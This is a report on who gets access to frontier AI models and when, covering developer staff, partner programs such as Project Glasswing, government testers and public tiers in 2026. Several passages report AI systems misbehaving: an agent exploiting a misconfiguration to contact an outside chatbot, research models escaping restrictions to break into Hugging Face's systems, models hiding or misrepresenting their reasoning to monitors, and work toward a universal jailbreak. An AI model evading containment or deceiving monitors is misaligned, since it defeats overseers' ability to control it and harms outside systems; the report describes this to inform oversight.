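# Who gets access to frontier AI models, and when: from developer staff to the general public

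## What access to an AI model consists of

The staff of the company that builds a frontier AI model, one of the most capable at the time, use it first. Selected outside organisations and government testers usually get access next, followed by paying customers and the general public. Models of similar capability that anyone can download are released later still. Companies and governments decide this order between them, and they changed it several times in 2026, so any statement about who can use a model needs a date.

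A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term similarly, for particularly capable AI that can handle many kinds of task. The standard rises as models improve, so the frontier models of 2019 would fall far short of it now.

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking permission. Everyone else sends requests to a computer that holds the weights and receives answers.

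Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse, redirect or report certain requests. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others operate outside the model, as filters on its inputs and outputs or as monitoring of what users do. A developer can switch off a filter for one customer and leave it on for another without changing the model, and much of the tiered access in 2026 works this way.

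An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. Agents are a large part of why computing power matters to access. Models run on specialised chips, and each token a model produces (a word or part of one) requires more calculation. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering therefore use more computing power, and an agent that works for hours uses far more still. Developers usually charge outside programmers by the token. When the AI company Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model search the operating system OpenBSD for security flaws, the search took 1,000 runs and about $20,000 of computing, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. It found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. Someone with the same model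 but a budget for only ten runs might well have found nothing.

### What can differ between two users

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, the decision to make a model or its parts available, from access, which is whether a particular person can put them to use. Access depends on money and hardware, on how much technical skill the tools require, and on whether the model suits the person's purpose, for instance in their language. The paper's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta offers for download. In early 2025, the chips needed to run it, even in compressed form, cost at least $200,000. Renting machines was often easier but also cost money.

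Those are limits on the user's side. The developer sets terms as well, and they vary along several lines at once.

Version and safeguards come first because they determine which model answers a request. Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable for the public, and Claude Mythos, which has reduced safeguards, for approved organisations. At the launch on June 9, Anthropic put classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, in front of Fable 5. They diverted requests on cybersecurity, most requests on biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output) to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions involved no diversion, and in those Fable performed about as well as Mythos. But the diverted sessions belong disproportionately to security researchers and biologists, so the average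 is a poor guide to their access. Developers can also remove safeguards one subject at a time. Anthropic's plan for biomedical researchers lifted the biology and chemistry filters and left the cybersecurity filters on.

How much computing power a user gets depends on what they pay and on the developer's capacity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a standard price of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it produces. A fast mode costs twice as much and generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. In June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, then charge subscribers extra for the model until the company had enough capacity.

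Access to a model is also limited to particular uses. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, approved security teams can by default work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, and on independent bug-hunting within the program's rules. Work for clients needs separate approval, and the program prohibits denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails) at every level.

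Access also ends, usually on a date nobody knows in advance. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to the program at its sole discretion. Governments can also interrupt access. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers in response to a US government directive. It later restored them.

Access also differs in whether the developer monitors use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy requires the company to keep prompts to its strongest models, and the models' responses, for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems scan them for harmful content. This changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected organisations whose contracts had promised that the company would store nothing, though some of them have since received exemptions. No developer monitors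 people who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

The last difference is the power to alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks the options by level of access. At the lowest level, outsiders have no access to the model. At the next levels, they can use it through an app, then through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests, then through an interface that also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data. Above that, users can download the weights, and at the highest level they also get the training data and code. Developers can revoke access at any level below the release of weights. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, stress that releasing the weights gives capable users a permanent ability to adapt a model.

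A scientist at Anthropic and a subscriber to its chatbot, both working on the same protein in June 2026, could have used the same model with very different access to it. The subscriber got it as Fable 5 on June 9 and lost it within days. During that time, most biology questions went to Opus 4.8 instead, the plan capped computing use, the public terms applied, and Anthropic stored the conversations. The subscriber could not change the model. The scientist had it as Mythos 5 before the launch, evidently with no diversion of biology questions, since Anthropic credits Mythos 5 with speeding up parts of its drug design work about tenfold. Staff also had looser limits on computing, and one in-house genomics project ran largely unattended for more than a week. Anthropic decides what its staff may use the model for and how closely to monitor them, and because it holds the weights, it can retrain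 the model if the work calls for it.

### Early or exclusive, testing or using

Early access means having a model before other people do. Exclusive access means having a capability that relevant rivals lack and cannot soon obtain. The roughly 50 organisations that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 had early access compared with the public. They did not have exclusive access compared with each other, since the group included rivals such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to Understanding AI. Their head start did not simply end when Fable 5 went on general sale two months later, because their terms had confined them to cybersecurity, which the public version blocked. Whether access is exclusive therefore depends on the capability and the rival in question, and cannot be determined from a launch date alone.

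A developer that withholds a model may still not be the only one with its capabilities, because someone else may build an equal model. The date when a developer opens access to its own model is therefore less informative than the access lag, which is the time until another group first has the same or an equal capability from any source.

Access also differs in what it permits. Evaluation access is permission to test a model and report on it, while operational access is permission to use it for one's own purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute had evaluation access to Fable 5 and, in a brief testing window, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the model's safeguards. The institute learned about the model and its weaknesses, whereas organisations with operational access to Mythos Preview could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

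In commercial testing, the distinction between testing and operational access is less clear. Anthropic gave some customers Fable 5 before launch so that they could try it out. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that in a day the model made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. This seems to be more than testing, because a tester who may keep the results has operational access in practice, even if the agreement defines it as testing.

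### The tiers

An access tier is a group of users who get the same model, in the same form, on the same terms and at about the same time. This report covers seven tiers.

| Tier | What its members typically get |
|---|---|
| Developer staff and leadership | New models before release, with safeguards and computing budgets that the company sets for itself |
| Trusted testers and partners | Pre-release or reduced-safeguard versions for approved purposes, such as securing software |
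| Government evaluators | Temporary use of a new model to test its capabilities and safeguards |
| Defense and intelligence customers | Models under negotiated contracts, where permitted uses can differ from the public terms |
| Enterprises | Public models in volume through an API or a cloud provider, with administrative controls and sometimes fine-tuning |
| Consumers | Public models through an app, with standard safeguards and usage limits |
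| Open-weight users | Weights to download, run and alter, without the developer's monitoring, if they have the hardware |

The rows run very roughly from earliest to latest access, but the order is not fixed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order of early June 2026 that provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before any trusted partner sees them. That would move government evaluators up a row. The June 12 directive barred foreign nationals, expressly including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As written, it let American subscribers keep access that foreign engineers at the company lost. In practice, the subscribers lost access too, because Anthropic suspended every customer.

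Tiers also overlap. Google and Microsoft build their own models, received Mythos Preview as partners, and resell Claude through their cloud services. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply for the lowest level of Anthropic's cyber program, which promises a decision in about two days. If approved, the researcher is both a consumer and a trusted partner. Government teams that attack their own systems to test them can apply for the next level, operational access. Within a single company, administrators grant the program's permissions by workspace or role, and operational access is limited to 75 approved users, so two colleagues can be in different tiers.

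Access tiers can involve promoting a model to some users as well as delaying access for others. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report on using AI access to favour cyber defenders, sorts the possible approaches into three categories: promote access, manage access, and deny by default. A developer that wants defenders to move first may have to actively promote the model to them.

### How staged release began

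The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI instead gave the public a version about 8% of the size.

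In May OpenAI called the approach staged release, which means gradually publishing a family of models so that people have time to study each one before the next appears. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI, an early case of evaluation access. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

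OpenAI considered their findings when deciding whether to publish the full model. In Cornell's survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Middlebury's result was a reason for caution, because its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI released the full model, including its weights, in November 2019, and reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then.

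The effect of the nine months of staging is hard to judge. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI carried out the last stage partly to give the field a complete test case. It reported no visible misuse, which fits the view that the original worry was exaggerated, but it also admitted that it could not see every threat.

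The access tiers of 2026 grew out of GPT-2's staged release but differ from it in two ways. OpenAI released smaller models first, whereas Anthropic gives every tier the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI also eventually made GPT-2's weights public, while Anthropic keeps the weights of Fable and Mythos to itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviewed systems announced from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed or limited access had already become more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. Solaiman saw a tension in every such choice, because restricting a model can limit the harm that people do with it but also concentrates power in the organisations that hold it.

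## Developer staff and leadership

Developer staff can use a model before their company has decided whether to release it, and some models are never used outside the company. Staff therefore have the longest lead of any tier. Outsiders know little about this early access, because a company can use a model internally without announcing it.

### Where internal deployment begins

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". In the paper, a system is a model plus what the company has built around it, such as its standing instructions and the databases it can search. Staff and customers can therefore use different systems built on the same weights. The in-house system may have different safeguards and wider permissions. Other AI systems, as well as people,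 may have access to it, and the company can apply it to especially valuable work, above all its own AI research.

Internal deployment begins when a developer's staff, or agents working for them, use a model to get work done other than testing the model itself. An engineer who runs a half-trained model to see whether it is improving is testing it, although a loose reading of the definition would count this as internal deployment. A strict reading would exclude all use after the company launches the model. It makes more sense to include staff use after launch, since staff may have looser limits than customers, and to include staff use of models the company never releases.

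OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI staff train, test and use the model in a sealed environment. The company relies on containment at this stage because it does not yet think that training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. It restricts what the model can touch, separates the model's work from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

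This isolation is not perfect. On September 20, an agent working on a training task exploited a misconfigured address system to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Staff can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

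Whether work counts as research or use can depend on whether it is judged by place or by purpose. OpenAI's example of a large research set-up is 10,000 agents that it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This was research judged by place, but its purpose looks more like use, since a solution would be valuable regardless of what the exercise taught OpenAI about the agents. A company can therefore get real work out of a model that has not yet passed the review for staff use.

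### The step from research to staff use

At OpenAI's second stage, employees use the model for their ordinary work, such as through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can now access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk because the model's actions directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

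Before a model gets this far, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. The company also replays records of past work by Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave in realistic tasks. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing anything down.

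Some public safeguards also apply to staff. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI runs classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same configuration for its employees as for the public. When employees use Codex, an automatic reviewer, on by default, sends risky-looking actions back to them. Monitors check all internal use of frontier models, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

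Staff use also serves as testing before release. When deciding on a release, OpenAI considers how the model behaved during staff use, and for its most capable models it reviews the alerts that monitors raised in that period. It also runs more safety tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and publishes its evaluation results.

OpenAI also paused its own staff's access to an unreleased model built for long tasks after the model, in limited internal use, took actions that its users did not want. The company restored access with a new monitor that can stop a session and ask the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the replay covered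 a small set of failures that OpenAI already knew about. The user can also tell the model to continue after a pause, so the safeguard depends partly on the judgement of an employee who wants the task finished.

The strength of the review depends on the evidence that OpenAI demands, and that standard is still developing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for success.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

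### Who inside a company can use what

Researchers working on a model get access first, often to a version that few colleagues see. Other staff may get access weeks or months later, or not at all. Employees can also get access for purposes other than improving the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians at universities could not use that model.

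Public evidence about executives' own access is very thin. Stix and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who told an interviewer that he thinks with AI and works with his colleagues. The remark shows that he uses AI in his own work, but not which model he meant, whether customers could already buy it, or whether it had the usual safeguards. Executives could presumably ask for the models their researchers use, but this is an inference from their authority, not a documented practice.

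Their power over other people's access is easier to establish. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was changing its safety rules by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but the advisory group and the board committee still appear in the November arrangements. If leadership also still makes the final decision, the people who decide when everyone else gets a model may be among its first users.

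Companies also let contractors use systems that the public cannot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap began in the same month that the company first deployed models with these safeguards, so for eleven months the filters applied to customers but not to these exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026.

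That is an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day. The total does not show how many of them touched on biology or whether anyone learned something dangerous. A model without classifiers also still has its training to refuse as a safeguard. Even so, the contractors used a version without some of the safeguards, which is similar to what Anthropic now offers only to approved organisations. The episode also shows that the label "internal" is a poor guide to how tightly a company controls access. OpenAI's rule is that staff get the same classifiers as the public, which would prevent a gap like this one if the rule also covers contractors.

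It is unclear how typical any of this is. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much is unknown about how companies organise internal deployment, and they found no public evidence on whether companies scrutinise their internal systems less. The 2026 disclosures fill part of this gap for two companies, but they cover the models and the monitoring in much more detail than which job titles have which permissions.

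### Mythos Preview, Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before giving its partners access in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, covers how the model was deployed and used, how the company monitored its training, and how well the model could keep secrets and reason without revealing its reasoning. These abilities are important during internal use because a model that helps write its developer's code could leave flaws in that code, or in the training of its successors, that would be hard to find later.

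In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims or reasoning that its developer would object to, is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. The argument covers only the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or expects to appear in particular circumstances. It still contradicts the common assumption that a model becomes dangerous mainly when the public gets it. Anthropic's internal safeguards include automated checks on records of past use, reviews of code changes, restricted environments and blocking classifiers. The company also reviews models before deploying them internally.

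Anthropic's *Risk Report* refers to two unreleased models as Model 1 and Model 2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, summarises Anthropic's disclosures about them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 1 is about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even internally, so most of the company's staff will probably never use it. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though its lead varies from test to test.

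Anthropic's staff rely "heavily" on Model 2 and Mythos 5 for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Mythos Preview, while only Anthropic had it, therefore gave staff a bigger capability advantage over the next-best Claude model than Model 2 did.

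The *Risk Report* appeared on August 14 and covers events up to July 15. If its description of heavy use reflects the situation on July 15, staff had been working with Model 2 for at least a month before the public heard of it.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons for not releasing it. Model 2 might be highly specialised for internal tasks, or Anthropic might consider it too dangerous to release or worry that it would speed up other developers. He describes it as internal-only, but Anthropic says only that it does not "currently" have plans to release it.

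Danger alone seems a rather weak explanation for withholding Model 2 from the public. Mythos 5 is nearly as capable, and Anthropic sells a filtered version of it to the public as Fable 5. It could presumably have done the same with Model 2. However, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. It may therefore have preferred not to have to justify a release. The specialisation theory also fits the evidence, as does Anthropic's own account that Model 2 was one experiment among many.

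Nearly everything that outsiders know about these models comes from Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the company's reasoning for the independent evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they did not inspect how Anthropic's staff use the models.

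### Stronger models behind closed doors

By November the gap seemed to have widened. On November 24, 2026, Mills, a reporter for Axios, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

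Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One concern was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. If so, the kind of monitoring OpenAI relies on for internal use becomes less reliable as the models improve.

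The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried about a model may be more likely to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is a much stronger claim than "somewhat more capable", the phrase Anthropic used for Model 2 in August. The sources may have been exaggerating, but it seems more likely that they meant newer models, given the mathematical results both companies have obtained with unreleased systems. Neither company denied that stronger models exist in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

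Anthropic also told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does little about a model that misbehaves in the hands of staff, who give it source code, computing power and long tasks that nobody watches step by step. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had made a similar point about the growing risks of internal development and testing. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and putting its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Those steps delay the next model for everyone, including staff.

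### Reasons to keep a model and reasons to sell it

The most detailed evidence on companies' incentives comes from interviews with researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and most of the others came from universities. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

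Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances. The paper also reports that 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research capabilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. This figure may be higher because its wording is broader. Field and colleagues then counted how many interviews contained each argument.

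| Argument | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | Keeping it internal | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce | Keeping it internal | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Keeping it internal | 6 |
| The company needs revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Release | 7 |
| Company culture and business model | Release | 6 |
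| Outside customers can find more uses for it | Release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Release | 3 |

These counts measure how often an argument came up, not how strong it is. The team did not randomly select the 182 people it invited, and only one author developed the categories. The interviews took place before Mythos Preview existed.

The argument about competitors depends on how much a model speeds up research. If it makes researchers much faster, every month of exclusive use lets the company build a better successor, and selling the model would give rivals the same help. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leader is best placed to extend its lead. The speedup was real but still moderate in mid-2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), citing the *Risk Report*, says that Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into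 its production systems, and that AI made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own account of using AI to accelerate its research in early September, while its chief scientist was expressing hope that the industry would slow down.

Serving customers takes up chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments. One participant in the interviews, a former frontier researcher, suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company would have to charge customers a very high price for selling access to make sense. The figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it applies only as long as the company has useful research for the extra chips to do.

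Fear of copying is mostly fear of distillation, because a model that outsiders cannot query is much harder to distil. One participant expected companies to keep their largest models internal for this reason and sell cheaper models trained from them. Customers would then get some of the benefit of a model they could never use directly.

The safety concerns raised in the interviews were mainly about other people misusing a model. A year later, the employees who spoke to Mills were at least as concerned about what the models themselves might do. Keeping a model internal is a sensible precaution if the main danger is misuse by outsiders, but if the company cannot control the model, the same evidence counts against using it internally and perhaps against training it at all.

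Developers also have financial reasons to release their models. The founder of a start-up told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Holding a model back is expensive when a competitor is selling one that is just as good. A researcher at a frontier company pointed out that outside customers are also better at finding uses for a model in fields its developer knows little about. And developers may not be able to keep their advances secret for long, since employees change jobs and other companies make the same discoveries.

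Participants imagined governments forcing companies to be more open about such models, or demanding access themselves. But a government that demands access for its own agencies doesn't give the public access. Field and colleagues note that participants generally used "internal deployment" to mean keeping a model from the public, but not necessarily from the state.

Events since the interviews have not settled whether companies will keep their research-capable models to themselves. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public even though its staff relied heavily on the model's twin, Mythos 5, for research and coding. This counts against the prediction that companies would keep such models to themselves, though Model 2 supports it. Some participants had expected companies to sell restricted or weaker versions and keep the full capabilities for themselves, which is closest to what has happened so far.

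The financial pressure to release a new model could weaken. It is strongest when a company has no other good product to sell. Once the company has a model that satisfies most customers, it can afford to keep a better one for its researchers, at least until a competitor releases something similar. It would have more reason to do so if the better model greatly sped up research.

### A product in waiting or an experiment?

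Model 2 is hard to classify. OpenAI's Astra, as it stood in August 2026, was a clear example of a product in waiting. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI meant to release Astra but slowed down because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Nothing Anthropic has disclosed about Model 2 suggests an intended launch or a specific obstacle to one.

Anthropic's explanation presents Model 2 as an experiment, but that description does not fit the staff's heavy use of the model very well. An experiment has served its purpose once researchers have learned what they wanted to know, whereas Model 2 was writing code and generating data for the company alongside a model that Anthropic sells. It may have started as an experiment, but by the summer it was probably closer to an internal production tool. The word "experiment" fits Model 1 better, since it was not widely deployed even among staff.

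The classification could change quickly. A company can revise its plans, or train a model a little further and sell the result under another name, and outsiders might not be able to tell. Even without a release, some of Model 2's ability will reach the public if Anthropic trains later models on data that Model 2 generates.

A model labeled experimental can still affect people outside the company that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its highest risk level, whether or not the company planned to deploy it.

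The access lag is also harder to estimate when a model has no release date, because outsiders may get an equally capable model while the original remains unreleased. Model 2 was only somewhat ahead of Mythos 5, so the release of Fable 5.2 in November may already have ended that lead, at least for work that Fable's filters allow.

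## Trusted testers and selected partners

The first people outside a developer to use its new frontier model usually work for organisations that the developer has invited or approved. Some look for faults in the model, some try a product before it goes on sale, and some receive a capability that the developer is withholding from everyone else.

Some testers get evaluation access so that they can look for faults in a model. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. More than 1,000 hours of testing under the bounty produced no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Early customers such as Stripe and the trading firm IMC also used the model on their own work before launch. This gave them a lead over their competitors, but most of that lead ended on June 9, when Anthropic began selling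 the model to anyone who wanted it.

Of the three kinds of access, only partner access is exclusive by design, because it works only if other people cannot get the same thing. For example, a tool that finds security flaws gives defenders an advantage only while attackers lack it. A developer cannot easily tell attackers from everyone else, so it turns nearly everyone away.

One organisation can fit more than one description. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, so it benefited much as a partner would.

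### Project Glasswing

The best-documented partner program is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview, bringing the total to roughly 50. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks when the program was announced.

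Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to scan code for flaws, probe finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system).

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches on the scale of the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

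The model found serious flaws in software that people had already examined closely. One, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had tested the line of code containing it five million times without catching the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. According to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) and dated May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

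On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications were underrepresented in the first group. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

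The June announcement named none of the newcomers, so the public learned of them piecemeal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that BT was the first British company to join publicly. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an invitation to Fifth Third, a US bank. The Free Press Journal reported in *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) that a few Indian organisations had also joined, but it could not identify them.

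### One model in two forms

In April Anthropic had no plans to sell Mythos Preview to the general public. It wanted to sell models that capable eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. Nine weeks later it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, at $10 for every million tokens sent to the model and $50 for every million it produced. The public paid the same for Fable 5.

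The two versions differed greatly in hacking ability, because Anthropic's classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic could therefore sell the public its best model for programming while reserving the model's hacking ability for approved users.

The US government also treated the two versions differently during the suspension it ordered in June. By June 27 it had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 was still restricted, according to Constantin (2026) in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*.

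Anthropic has kept the pairing through two updates. It released Fable 5.1 to the public by September 1 and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two cost the same, but Mythos 5.2 requires approval. Most Claude applications still divert flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

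Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of how much the safeguards limit users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 scored nearly the same on a test of scientific research tasks, at 74.6% and 75.3%. Anthropic gives no score for Fable on a test of rediscovering known security flaws, where Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, so by November an Opus model without safeguards was better at this task than the Mythos model of two months earlier. For a security team, permission to work without safeguards may matter as much as which model it gets.

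A third arrangement, available since August, gives customers a restricted model's results but does not let them instruct the model. Claude Security, a tool for large business customers, can use Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and list flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious customer cannot steer the model towards writing an attack. The arrangement narrows the gap between companies in the partner programs and those outside them, but only for the tasks that Anthropic has built into the tool.

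### OpenAI's programs

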